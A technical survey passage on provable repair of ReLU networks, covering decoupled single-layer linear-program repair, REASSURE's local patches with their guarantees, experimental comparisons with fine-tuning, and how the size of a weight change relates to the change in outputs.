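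The linear program has one row for each inequality and one column for each weight in the layer, plus extra variables for the norm. The total time is polynomial in the problem's size. To make a classifier choose a certain class, the engineer writes one inequality for each other class, requiring its score to be lower than the desired class's score. With nine classes, each image needs eight inequalities, so 752 images need 6,016.

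Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the algorithm with the network N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). They require an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where it is −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it is −1. With the weight changes numbered as before and the old outputs subtracted, the conditions on the output changes are

−0.5 ≤ −0.5Δ2 ≤ −0.3

0.8 ≤ 1.5(Δ3 − Δ2) + Δ4 ≤ 1

The first line requires Δ2 to be between 0.6 and 1. Raising Δ2 lowers the output at x = 1.5, which must rise, so the best choice is the minimum, Δ2 = 0.6. The second line then requires 1.5Δ3 + Δ4 to be at least 1.7. A unit of Δ3 adds more to this sum than a unit of Δ4, so the smallest L1 solution is Δ3 = 1.7/1.5, or about 1.133, with Δ4 = 0. The total change is about 1.733. In the L-infinity norm, the smallest change is 0.68, with Δ2 = 0.6 and Δ3 = Δ4 = 0.68.

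The L1 repair gives exactly −0.8 at x = 0.5 and −0.2 at x = 1.5, but the output now jumps at the boundary x = 1. To the left of the boundary it is −1.6x, which reaches −1.6 at x = 1. To the right it is −1.6x + 2.133x − 1, which starts at about −0.47. The original network was continuous and had the value −1 at this point, and neither requirement applied there.

The new weights would not work in an ordinary network, where the second unit would compute ReLU(2.133x − 1). That unit would already be on at x = 0.5, making the output −0.73 instead of −0.8. The smallest L1 repair of the ordinary network has Δ2 = 0.6, Δ3 = 1.2 and Δ4 = −0.1, for a total of 1.9. It moves the boundary to exactly x = 0.5, so the second unit still outputs 0 there.

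### Repairing a polytope

For infinitely many inputs, the algorithm first divides the given polytopes into linear regions and lists the vertices of each. It then treats these vertices, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points, as a finite list of inputs. This is enough because the regions of a decoupled network do not move.

For a vertex that several regions share, Sotoudeh and Thakur compute a separate Jacobian for each region, using the activation pattern of its interior.

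For example, the output might be required to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The key points are 0.5 and 1 for the left region and 1 and 1.5 for the right region. At 0.5, the output is −0.5 − 0.5Δ2, which is in range if Δ2 is between −0.2 and 0.6. At 1, approached from the left, the output is −1 − Δ2, so Δ2 must be between −0.6 and −0.2. Only Δ2 = −0.2 satisfies both conditions. The right region then meets its conditions with Δ3 and Δ4 at zero, so changing one weight repairs the whole interval. The output falls from −0.4 to −0.8 in the left region and rises to −0.7 in the right region, with no jump between them. An ordinary network with the same altered weight would compute the same function, because the change doesn't switch any unit on or off.

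### Three experiments

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning, which continues training on the inputs to be corrected. Their main version adjusted all the weights and ran until the network's output was correct on every such input. A modified version adjusted one layer, penalised large changes, and stopped early. They measured drawdown, the accuracy lost on inputs that the repair was not meant to affect, and generalisation, the accuracy gained on similar inputs that were not in the repair set.

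#### Misclassified photographs

SqueezeNet is an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters. Restricted to nine classes, it was right on 93.6% of ordinary test photographs but only 18.6% of 752 photographs collected because such networks tend to misclassify them. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten layers separately, using 100, 200, 400 or all 752 of the difficult photographs. They measured drawdown on about 500 ordinary photographs.

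| Images to correct | LP repair, best layer | LP repair, worst layer | Fine-tuning, two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 39.0% | 10.2% and 8.2% |
| 200 | 1.1% | 40.8% | 9.6% and 9.6% |
| 400 | 5.1% | 51.4% | 13.8% and 11.1% |
| 752 | 5.3% | 58.8% | 15.4% and 13.4% |

With all 752 images, repairing the best layer gave a drawdown of 5.3%, less than half that of fine-tuning. But Sotoudeh and Thakur chose that layer by its drawdown on the same photographs used to measure the 5.3%, which somewhat favours their method in the comparison. The worst layer had a drawdown of 58.8%, even though its repair was also the smallest possible for that layer, so a minimal weight change does not by itself explain low drawdown. Later layers consistently did better than earlier ones, which gives engineers some guidance when they cannot test every layer.

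The same choice affects the running times. Repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes and 2 hours 33 minutes for the two fine-tuning runs. Finding the best layer by repairing the layers one after another took 4 hours 10 minutes, and repairing them in parallel took 1 hour 26 minutes. Most of the time went into computing Jacobians, for which the software had no efficient routine.

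Modified fine-tuning caused almost no drawdown, but it never got more than 28% of the difficult images right.

#### Digits in fog

The second network had three layers and classified handwritten digits. It was 96.5% accurate on clear images and 19.5% accurate on images with artificial fog. A straight line from a clear image to its foggy version contains every intermediate amount of fog, and Sotoudeh and Thakur required the correct label along the whole line. One hundred lines, each crossing about 80 linear regions, produced 16,024 key points. They did not try to repair the first layer, because its 784 inputs would have made the linear program too large. Fine-tuning used the same number of points, sampled at random from the lines.

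The table gives drawdown on clear images, followed by generalisation to other foggy ones, both in percentage points.

| Lines | LP, layer 2 | LP, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 56.0 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 27.5 |
| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 36.5 / 22.4 | 3.8 / 51.0 |
| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 85.2 / −8.2 (did not finish) | 4.7 / 55.8 |
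| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 | 3.2 / 60.0 |

The results of fine-tuning depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a rate of 0.05, fine-tuning badly damaged the network. At 0.01, with 25 lines or more, it had lower drawdown and better generalisation than repairing layer 3. Repairing layer 2 still had the lowest drawdown, but with 100 lines its drawdown was 0.8 points lower than fine-tuning's, while its generalisation was 17 points worse. Fine-tuning took under two seconds, compared with 18 seconds for repairing layer 3 and 11 minutes for layer 2.

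Sotoudeh and Thakur say that fine-tuning generalised slightly better in exchange for higher drawdown, but this description does not fit the comparison with layer 3. The linear program did have two advantages that the table omits, since it guaranteed the right label at every point of every line and had no learning rate to choose. With only ten lines, it also did better than both fine-tuning settings.

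#### Aircraft advisories

The third experiment used the ACAS Xu network that Goldberger and colleagues had tried to repair. The rule it broke covers a five-dimensional set of inputs, too many dimensions for listing the regions with the tools of the time, so Sotoudeh and Thakur took ten two-dimensional slices that contained violations. The rule also permits either of two advisories, and a linear program cannot express "one or the other". At each key point they therefore required whichever of the two had the higher score in the original network. (Checking vertices covers the interior of a region only if all its vertices require the same advisory.)

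The repair took 21.2 seconds for more than 150,000 key points, including 7 seconds in the LP solver. The repaired network gave the right advisory at all 5,466 test points where the original had been right, and at 5,176 of another 5,466 where the original had been wrong. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more, leaving 216 wrong instead of 290, but it also made the network wrong at 650 points where it had been right. Sotoudeh and Thakur stopped fine-tuning after 78 minutes, when it had still not met all its requirements.

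The linear program found a repair in the last layer that satisfied the requirements and proved that no other layer had one. No ReLU follows the last layer of this network, so the repair did not depend on decoupling. It combined the output-layer program of 2020 with the key points of 2019.

Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast their 21 seconds with the several days in which Goldberger and colleagues corrected only three points, but the two groups attempted different tasks. The earlier experiment stalled while a verifier was checking the rule over all five dimensions, whereas the 2021 experiment guaranteed the rule only on ten flat slices.

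### The limits of the 2021 method

A repair is minimal only for the layer the engineer chose, and another layer may need a smaller change. Some layers have no repair. When the repair set included all 752 images, two of SqueezeNet's ten layers had none, and the search for a repair in a third ran out of time. A proof that a layer has no repair applies only to the decoupled network. An ordinary network might still have a repair in the same layer, because changing its weights can switch units on, whereas a value unit in the decoupled network stays off if its partner is off.

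Changing several layers at once would bring back the products of unknowns. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, points out that these products take the problem outside the linear arithmetic of existing verifiers. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest either repairing one layer after another or using quadratic constraints, which are much harder to solve in general. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, instead split the network into parts and search for a small change in each.

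A decoupled network has twice as many parameters as the original and needs up to twice the computation. The channels differ only in the repaired layer, so a program can reduce this overhead by storing only that layer twice, sharing the computation before it, and running only the later layers separately. Repairing the output layer adds no overhead. The jumps at region boundaries are harder to avoid, and they might matter for a controller, where a tiny change in a sensor reading could cause a large change in the response.

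In 2021, polytope repair was practical only for lines and planes because it depends on listing regions and their vertices. Yarbrough and colleagues have since listed every region of a five-input aircraft network of similar size in seconds, but a full repair would also need all the vertices, each of which adds rows to the linear program.

Researchers have not yet compared the method with most of its successors under equal conditions. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 ways of correcting networks and found that retraining the whole model corrected more errors than changing single layers. It lists the 2021 method but did not test it. The two single-layer methods it tested were Refaeli and Katz's and one that adds small patch networks. Solving for one layer's weights has since spread to other architectures. *WARP* (2026) describes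 repairing one inner layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, by repeatedly solving a quadratic program based on a linear approximation.

The 2021 method also minimises the size of the weight change, not its effect on other inputs. Researchers began to minimise that effect directly in 2021 and 2022.

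## 2021 and 2022: minimising the change in outputs instead of the change in weights

Fu and Li (2021) proposed a repair method called REASSURE in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. REASSURE leaves the trained weights unchanged and measures the size of a repair by how much the outputs change. Fu and Li argue that even a small change to the weights can alter the network's function everywhere. REASSURE instead adds the output of a small extra network, called a patch, to the output of the original. The patch acts on the linear region that contains the faulty input and fades out just beyond the region's edges. A linear program finds the patch that changes the outputs least.

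### The program for one region

On a linear region A, the network computes an affine function f(x). The patch adds another affine function, p(x) = c·x + d, where c is a list of coefficients and d is a constant. The engineer states the requirement as linear inequalities that the patched output f(x) + p(x) must satisfy everywhere in A. Among the patches that satisfy them, the linear program finds the one whose largest absolute value on A is smallest.

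Both f and p are affine on A, so their extremes occur at its vertices. That gives a linear program with the unknowns c, d and H:

minimise H, subject to −H ≤ p(v) ≤ H and the output requirements on f(v) + p(v), for every vertex v of A

The vertices are known numbers, so the problem contains no products of two unknowns. If the network has several outputs, each gets its own c and d, and all outputs share the same limit H. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten scores has 7,851 unknowns, regardless of how many weights it has.

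Changing one layer of a decoupled network also adds an affine function on each region, but the same weights determine that function on every region, so a correction in one region affects others. A patch does not link regions in this way. It also doesn't require the engineer to choose a layer, a choice that mattered greatly in Sotoudeh and Thakur's photograph experiment.

### A region with four corners

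Fu and Li illustrate the program with two inputs between 0 and 1 and one output, which must lie between 0 and 2. On the faulty region f = 3x1 + x2 − 1, and the vertices are (1,0), (1,1), (0.5,1) and (0.2,0.4). A network with this region and this formula is

ReLU(2x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + 2x2 − 1)

with both units on. At (1,1) the output is 3. It exceeds 2 inside the triangle with corners (1,0), (1,1) and (2/3,1), which makes up about 30% of the region.

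The patch printed in the paper, −x1/2 − x2/2, is wrong. It brings the output at (1,1) down to 2, but it also lowers the output at (0.2,0.4) from 0 to −0.3 and creates a small triangle of new faults around that corner. The patch 3/7 − (5/7)(x1 + x2) avoids this.

| Vertex | Original output | With −x1/2 − x2/2 | With 3/7 − (5/7)(x1 + x2) | Change made by the second patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 12/7, about 1.71 | −2/7 |
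| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 6/7, about 0.86 | −9/14 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With the second patch, the outputs at all four vertices lie between 0 and 2, and so does every output in between. The largest change is 1, and no repair of any kind can make it smaller, because the output at (1,1) has to fall from 3 to at most 2.

Other patches do equally well by this measure. The patch −f/3 multiplies the old output by 2/3, which reduces the range from 0–3 to 0–2, and its largest change is also 1. The patch 1/4 − (5/4)x1 has the same largest change, although it lowers the output at (1,0) by 1 where no change was necessary. The program minimises only the largest change, so a solver may return any of the three. All three alter outputs in the 70% of the region that had no fault, but they keep those outputs within the limits.

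### Doing without the vertices

Four vertices are easy to list, but a region with hundreds of input dimensions can have far too many to list. Fu and Li use the dual program to avoid listing them.

Each requirement limits an affine function of x throughout the region, say u·x + w ≤ r, where u and w depend on the patch. Finding the largest value of u·x over the region is a linear program. By duality, the requirement holds exactly when some combination of the region's inequalities, with nonnegative multipliers, implies it. The solver can therefore search for the patch and the multipliers at the same time, instead of checking the requirement at every vertex.

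If the region's inequalities are a_i·x ≤ b_i, the requirement becomes

λ_1 a_1 + λ_2 a_2 + … = u and λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + … + w ≤ r, with every λ_i ≥ 0

Here the a_i and b_i are known, while u and w are affine in c and d, so all these conditions are linear in the unknowns. The limits −H ≤ p(x) ≤ H can be rewritten in the same way. For a bounded, nonempty region, the two programs have the same optimum.

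In the example, the region's inequalities are x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1, x1 + 2x2 ≥ 1 and 2x1 − x2 ≥ 0. With the second patch, the output is (16/7)x1 + (2/7)x2 − 4/7. Multiplying the first two inequalities by 16/7 and 2/7 and adding them shows that the output is at most 16/7 + 2/7 − 4/7 = 2. Multiplying the other two by 4/7 and 6/7 and adding them gives (16/7)x1 + (2/7)x2 ≥ 4/7, so the output is at least 0. These four multipliers prove the requirement for the whole region, so there is no need to enumerate its vertices.

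The dual program stays manageable as the number of inputs grows. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels, 200 hidden units and ten classes, at most 1,768 inequalities describe a region inside the pixel box. Making one class win takes nine requirements, and limiting the patch on ten outputs takes another 20, so the program has 29 sets of up to 1,768 multipliers, or about 51,000 in all. A solver can handle that many, whereas listing the vertices might never finish.

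The same technique works for a change to one layer of a decoupled network. Within a region, the coefficients of the network's output are affine in the weight change, so an engineer can again impose a requirement on the whole region without listing its vertices. The engineer still has to find the regions.

### Switching the patch off

The patch formula p(x) has a value everywhere, so a second piece has to confine it to A. Fu and Li call this piece the support network. For each inequality that bounds the region, let s be the margin by which x satisfies it, so that s is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Two ReLU units compute

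ReLU(γs + 1) − ReLU(γs)

This equals 1 when s ≥ 0. Outside the region, it falls linearly to 0 at s = −1/γ and remains 0 for smaller s. A larger slope γ makes the patch end more abruptly.

With m inequalities, the support network adds the m results and computes S = ReLU(sum − m + 1). Inside the region every result is 1, so S is 1. If x violates an inequality by 1/γ or more, the result for that inequality is 0, so the sum is at most m − 1 and S is 0.

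The obvious next step would be to multiply p(x) by S, but a ReLU network cannot multiply two quantities that both depend on its input. Fu and Li use a subtraction instead. Let K be the largest absolute value of p over all permitted inputs. The correction added to the output is then

ReLU(p + KS − K) − ReLU(−p + KS − K)

When S is 1, the K terms cancel and the correction is p. When S is 0, one unit receives p − K and the other −p − K. Neither input can be positive, so the correction is zero. When S is between 0 and 1, the correction is p moved toward zero by K(1 − S), or zero if that would change its sign.

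In the example, K is 1 because p ranges from 3/7 at (0,0) to −1 at (1,1). The two edges on the border of the input box need no switch, since no input lies beyond them. The remaining switches are for x1 + 2x2 ≥ 1 and 2x1 − x2 ≥ 0. The point (0.9, 0), where p is about −0.214, violates the first inequality by 0.1. With γ = 1, S is 0.9 and the correction is −0.114, so the output falls from 1.8 to about 1.69. With γ = 5, S is 0.5 and the correction is zero. Any γ above about 2.1 switches the patch off at this point.

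The repaired network is still a continuous ReLU network, whereas the output of a decoupled one can jump at a region boundary. For a controller, this difference may matter less than it seems, because keeping the repair local makes the output very sensitive to the input in the narrow strip where the patch fades out. With γ = 100, the output in the example can change there at a rate of about 200 per unit of x2, compared with a steepest slope of 3 in the original network.

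The large slope also shows that the size of the change in weights has little to do with the size of the change in outputs. Raising γ confines the patch more tightly, so it changes fewer outputs, but it also makes some of the added weights larger.

### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem states that the repaired network meets the requirement at every point in every region REASSURE has patched. Repairing one faulty input therefore also fixes any undetected faults in the same region.

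According to the completeness theorem, REASSURE always finds a repair, both for individual faulty inputs and for whole faulty regions, a guarantee the decoupled method lacks. If y is any output that satisfies the requirement, the patch y − f(x) is affine, because f is affine on the region, and adding it makes the output equal to y throughout the region. The linear program therefore always has at least one solution, and it is used to find a patch that changes the output less.

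Both theorems assume one consistent requirement per region, and Tao and colleagues point out what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose the inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5 lie in one region, and their outputs must be at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5 respectively. An affine function that meets the first two conditions rises by at least 0.1 between 2.5 and 3, so it must reach at least 0.6 at 3.5, and no patch can satisfy all three conditions. The published REASSURE program does not detect the conflict and returns a wrong network. Two neighbouring regions with different requirements can also cause a violation on their common boundary.

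The theorem on side effects says that for each patched region A there is a number Γ such that, for every γ ≥ Γ,

1. the outputs on any linear region that does not touch A stay exactly as they were, and
2. any neighbour of A that met the requirement before the repair still meets it afterwards.

Outputs in the neighbouring regions may therefore change, but no correct output becomes incorrect. Only part of the patch applies near the edge of A, and a large γ makes that part shrink faster than p can grow.

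The minimality theorem compares REASSURE with other repairs. Let f̃ be any ReLU network that is linear on A and meets the requirement there. Then there is a Γ such that, for every γ ≥ Γ,

max |f̃(x) − f(x)| ≥ max |correction added by the patch at x|

where both maxima run over all permitted inputs. To see why, note that on A the difference between f̃ and f is affine, so it is one of the candidates in the linear program, and its largest value there is at least the optimal H. The patch reaches H on A. Outside A, p may keep growing, so γ has to be large enough for the correction to fade before it exceeds H. If γ is too small, the largest change may lie outside the region that the program optimised.

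The condition that f̃ be linear on A excludes networks that bend inside the region. For a single output between fixed limits, this does not increase the smallest possible change. An affine patch can always bring the region's outputs into the permitted range, as −f/3 does in the example, with a largest change equal to the largest violation, and every repair must change the output by at least that much. With several outputs, the theorem does not rule out a smaller repair that bends inside the region.

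The theorems prove that a suitable Γ exists, but Fu and Li leave open the problem of finding a lower bound for it, so an engineer can't use these results to choose γ.

### Digits, watermarks, aircraft and photographs

Fu and Li first repaired 100 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. The repair raised the network's test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%, whereas a repair by the decoupled method lowered it to 96.1%. The 100 digits came from the 10,000-image test set itself, so correcting them accounts for the whole one-point gain. The patches did no measurable harm, but the result is no evidence that the network became better at reading new digits. The decoupled method also corrected the 100 digits, so its lower accuracy means that it misclassified about 290 more of the other images than the original network did. Its score might have been different with another choice of layer.

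The difference was much larger for watermarks. After Fu and Li removed 50 of them, accuracy on ordinary digits was 96.8%, compared with 4.8% for the weight-minimal method of Goldberger and colleagues. Fu and Li obtained the 4.8% figure by measuring repaired networks that the method's developers had published, rather than by running the method themselves. The figure is credible because Goldberger and colleagues reported an average of 4.9% for sets of 50 watermarks, with individual results between 0.2% and 20%.

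Those weight changes minimised the L-infinity norm, however, and minimising the L1 norm did less damage. With five watermarks, Goldberger and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 86% for L1 and 59% for L-infinity. They did not pursue L1 further because their solver became too slow. The comparison with REASSURE therefore shows that a minimal weight change can ruin a network that a minimal output change leaves intact, but it used the more harmful of the two norms.

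The third experiment repaired regions instead of single inputs. It used a collision-avoidance network with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units, related to the ACAS Xu networks but smaller. With so few inputs, it is possible to list every linear region to which a safety rule applies, and 87 of them were faulty. Fu and Li repaired these regions with both REASSURE, which needed 87 separate patches, and the decoupled method.

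AlexNet, a photograph classifier with tens of millions of weights, was too large to repair in the same way. It takes in more than 150,000 numbers per image, and the linear program for a region of that space would be enormous. Fu and Li therefore attached the patch to a late hidden layer and treated that layer's outputs as the inputs to be repaired. The layers that follow also form a ReLU network, so soundness and completeness carry over. However, the patch is now local in features rather than pixels. It acts on every photograph whose features fall into the repaired region, and two such photographs may have little in common pixel by pixel. That could spread a correction to similar cases, or to images that did not need it.

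### The price of a patch

The added network is large. Tao and colleagues give the number of new parameters for each repaired region as

(inputs + 1) × (outputs + hidden units) + 1

Most of the parameters that a patch adds belong to the support network, which needs one linear function of the input for every hidden unit of the original network. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, a single patch adds 164,851 parameters to a network with 89,610. One hundred patches in different regions add more than 16 million. The formula gives 521 parameters for each region of the small aircraft network, so its 87 patches add 45,327, about 16 times the size of the original. A decoupled network is at most twice the size of the original, however many inputs the engineer repairs.

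A program could avoid most of this overhead by storing the activation pattern of each repaired region and adding p(x) only when an input has that pattern. It would not need the support network, but its output would jump at the edge of the region. The support network was built partly to keep the output continuous.

To repair a rule rather than a list of inputs, REASSURE must add a patch for every faulty region the rule touches. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which describes a rival method, gives as its main objection that one rule can cover a very large number of activation patterns when the inputs are high-dimensional. The aircraft experiment was feasible because a network with three inputs and 125 hidden units has few regions.

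The opposite problem arises when the aim is to correct unlisted inputs. The guarantee extends to the rest of the region, but the regions of ordinary trained networks are small, so another picture of the same digit will usually fall outside. Tao and colleagues later tested the method on foggy digits and measured no loss of accuracy on clear images and no gain on other foggy ones. That suits an owner who wants to change the label of one image, but an engineer who shows a network 100 foggy digits presumably wants it to handle other foggy digits too.

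Fu and Li ran all four comparisons themselves. Majd and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method, tested REASSURE on their controller for a prosthetic ankle. When the rule was a fixed upper limit on the ankle's angle, REASSURE repaired 97% of the faulty samples in 14 seconds and introduced no new faults. The integer program of Majd and colleagues repaired 99% in about four minutes and introduced new faults in 0.09% of the samples that had been safe. The average difference between repaired and original outputs was larger for REASSURE, at 2.3 against 1.4. This does not contradict REASSURE's minimality theorem, because REASSURE minimises the largest change on a region and not the average, and a repair can be minimal by one of these measures without being minimal by the other.

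The second rule limited how much the angle could change from one moment to the next. Here REASSURE repaired only 19% of the faulty samples, and 85% of the samples that had been safe became faulty. A patch confined to a few regions should not do so much damage, so the result may be partly due to the choice of γ or to how Majd and colleagues applied the program. In principle, a linear program can impose this rule at each vertex as easily as a fixed limit, because the previous angle is one of the network's inputs and the rule is therefore a linear inequality in the input and output together.

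## Whether staying near the trained weights keeps the outputs close

Engineers who minimise a weight change are usually trying to protect the outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur choose the smallest Δ for this reason, expecting it to keep a repair local and preserve what the network already did correctly. A small enough weight change always keeps the outputs close, but in a deep network it may have to be very small, and some very large weight changes have no effect on the outputs.

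### The sensitivity constant

If only one layer changes and no unit switches, changing each weight by at most ε changes output k by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in row k of J, which is the sensitivity constant at the input. In the running example, this constant is at most 5 on [0,2], so changing the two weights and the bias by at most 0.01 each changes outputs on the interval by at most 0.05.

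The constant grows with the size of the input and with depth. To see how fast, take a network without biases, with L layers of weights and at most W units or inputs in any layer. Let R be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit, and suppose each weight in layer l changes by up to ε.

Layer l receives at most W numbers, none larger than R^(l−1) times the largest input, because each earlier layer multiplies the largest number it receives by at most R. The earlier bound that holds for any activation pattern multiplies ε by the sum of these numbers, and then by R for each of the L − l later layers. One output therefore changes by at most

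W R^(L−1) × (largest input) × ε

whichever layer changed and whether or not any unit switches. For a network with four layers of weights, W = 100, R = 10 and pixel values up to 1, the constant is 100,000. A budget of 0.001 per weight then guarantees only that a score moves by no more than 100, and one more layer raises that figure to 1,000. The exact constant from J is never larger and can be far smaller, since units that are off contribute nothing and positive and negative weights partly cancel.

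*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier bound for changes in every layer at once. Its constant, (W × largest input + 1) W L² R^(L−1), contains the same power of R.

### Large weight changes without effect

A large weight change, on the other hand, may have no effect at all. In the example, the second unit is off for every x below 1. Lowering its weight from 1 to −1,000 keeps it off there, so every output on [0,1] stays exactly as it was. (At x = 1.5 the same change switches the unit off and lowers the output from −1 to −1.5.)

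Weight changes can cancel when both units are on. Raising the weights into both units by 100 gives −101x + 101x − 1, so the output stays at −1 on all of [1,2]. The same change does affect the output below x = 1. For example, N(0.5) falls from −0.5 to −1 in the ordinary network, and to −50.5 in the decoupled one, where the second unit stays off and so does not cancel the change in the first. Other changes cancel at only one input. With Δ3 = −2 and Δ4 = 3, the output stays the same at x = 1.5, but rises by 1 at x = 1 and falls by 1 at x = 2.

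A wide layer that connects 4,096 units to 4,096 others has about 16.8 million weights. Preserving ten scores on 5,000 images takes 50,000 rows of J, so at least 99.7% of the independent directions in weight space have no effect on those scores while the activation patterns hold. Preserving the layer's own output for those images is much harder. If the 5,000 input vectors to the layer span all 4,096 dimensions, any change to the weights alters its output for at least one image. *Past, Future, All at Once* (2026), which studies how to train a network on a new task without losing an old one, notes that this can easily happen. It proposes a looser condition that protects the loss on the old task instead of each layer's output, although that condition is exact only for very small changes.

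If only one layer changes and the pattern stays fixed, J is constant, so a harmless direction stays harmless at any distance. When all layers train together, J changes during training. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) measured the resulting forgetting. When the training program recalculated the harmless directions at every step, forgetting fell from 0.134 to 0.00003 as the step size fell from 0.1 to 0.003. When it calculated them only once, forgetting stayed near 0.5.

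### Rescaling and path values

Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). With c = 1,000, the second unit of the example computes ReLU(1000x − 1000) and has an outgoing weight of 0.001. Its incoming weight and bias have each moved by 999, but N is still the same function.

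With c = 0.01, the unit computes ReLU(0.01x − 0.01) and its outgoing weight is 100. The network still computes the same function, but lowering the incoming weight by 0.01 now makes the unit output 0 for every input, and N(2) falls from −1 to −2.

Yi and colleagues prove that any measure that changes under such rescaling gives different values to some pair of networks with identical outputs. To avoid this, they describe a network by its path values. A path runs from an input or a bias to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a unit multiplies one factor by c and divides the next by c, so the product stays the same. The example has three paths: from x through the first unit (value −1), from x through the second unit (value 1), and from the second unit's bias (value −1).

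Gonon and colleagues turned path values into a bound on the output change. If no weight changes sign, then

sum of absolute output changes ≤ max(largest input, 1) × sum of absolute changes in path values

In the network with c = 1,000, the path values are the same as in the original, so the bound is correctly zero. In the network with c = 0.01, lowering the incoming weight by 0.01 reduces a path value from 1 to 0. The bound at x = 2 is therefore 2, while the true change is 1. The theorem also covers networks with pooling and with connections that skip layers, but not the attention layers of language models.

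The bound does not account for cancellation between paths. Raising both weights in the example by 100 changes the path values by a total of 200, so the bound at x = 2 is 400, even though the output there does not change. The theorem also does not cover changes that reverse a weight's sign.

A large network has too many paths to list, but if only one layer changes, a single forward pass gives the sum over all of them. The pass takes an input of all ones and uses the absolute changes in that layer's weights, the absolute values of all other weights, and zero for the biases in later layers. The result is a sum of the |Δ_i|, each multiplied by a fixed number, so a linear program can minimise it as easily as the L1 norm. This would give repairs whose size does not depend on how the hidden units are scaled.

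Gonon and colleagues tested the idea on pruning, which removes the least important weights of a network, usually the smallest ones. When they removed between 10% and 80% of the weights from the image classifier ResNet-18, ranking weights by the paths through them gave the same final accuracy as ranking them by size. They then randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning. Ranking by size selected different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while ranking by paths selected the same weights as before.

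### One edit made in four ways

Suppose N(1.5) should rise by 0.2, from −1 to −0.8. The weight changes must satisfy

−1.5Δ2 + 1.5Δ3 + Δ4 = 0.2

| Edit | L1 norm | L-infinity norm | Change at x = 0.5 | Change at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ2 = −0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.267 |
| Δ3 = 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.267 |
| Δ2 = −0.05, Δ3 = Δ4 = 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Δ4 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

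The first two edits are the smallest in the L1 norm, and the third is the smallest in the L-infinity norm. In every row, the change at x = 2 is the largest on [0,2]. The bias edit is the largest in both norms, but it never changes an output by more than 0.2. No edit can have a smaller maximum output change, because N(1.5) has to change by 0.2.

The two smallest L1 edits have the same size but affect different inputs. Changing Δ2 alters the output for every input between 0 and 1, whereas changing Δ3 in a decoupled network alters none of these outputs. In an ordinary network, the Δ3 edit also moves the region boundary from 1 to about 0.88, so it affects a small range of inputs just below 1. A program that minimises the L1 norm could return either edit.

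### Minimising the change at chosen inputs

To find the edit that disturbs the outputs least, the engineer picks a set of inputs to preserve and solves a different linear program:

minimise t, subject to

J_e Δ = 0.2 at the edited input e, and

−t ≤ J_p Δ ≤ t at every preserved input p

The unknowns are t and the weight changes. If the network has several outputs, each preserved input contributes a pair of inequalities per output. An ordinary network also needs sign constraints at the edited and preserved inputs. The program for the smallest weight change keeps the first constraint, drops the second, and minimises the norm of Δ instead of t. The only input it uses is the one to be edited.

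The result depends heavily on which inputs are preserved. If they are 0.25 and 2, the program finds a solution with t = 0, Δ3 = −0.4 and Δ4 = 0.8. The outputs at those inputs do not change, but N(1), which was not among the preserved outputs, rises by 0.4. The edit has an L1 norm of 1.2, nine times the minimum.

To preserve the whole interval [0,2] in a decoupled network, the engineer lists the vertices 0, 1 and 2, with separate rows for the two regions that meet at 1. Since 1.5 is halfway between 1 and 2, the change there is the average of the changes at those vertices. For that average to be 0.2 with neither change above 0.2, both must equal 0.2. This forces Δ4 = 0.2 and Δ2 = Δ3, which is the bias edit plus an optional equal change to both weights.

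Setting Δ2 = Δ3 = 0.2 does not raise t, but it changes the outputs for inputs below 1 for no benefit. A second program that holds t at 0.2 and minimises the L1 norm of Δ leaves only the bias edit. Minimising the weight change is useful even to an engineer who cares only about outputs, because it helps choose between equally good solutions.

The weight program also corresponds to an extreme assumption about the preserved inputs, namely that the entries of their rows can take any values between −B and B. The worst such row has entries of B or −B whose signs match those of Δ, and it changes the output by B times the L1 norm of Δ. Minimising the L1 norm therefore minimises the largest output change over all such rows. Real rows vary much less. In the example, the rows for inputs between 1 and 2 all have the form (−x, x, 1), so equal changes to the two weights cancel, and a program that includes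 the rows can use this.

The overlap between rows determines how much harm a minimal weight change does. Let b be the row at the edited input and a the row at a preserved one. The smallest change in the Euclidean norm is a multiple of b, and it moves the preserved output by

0.2 × (a · b) / (b · b)

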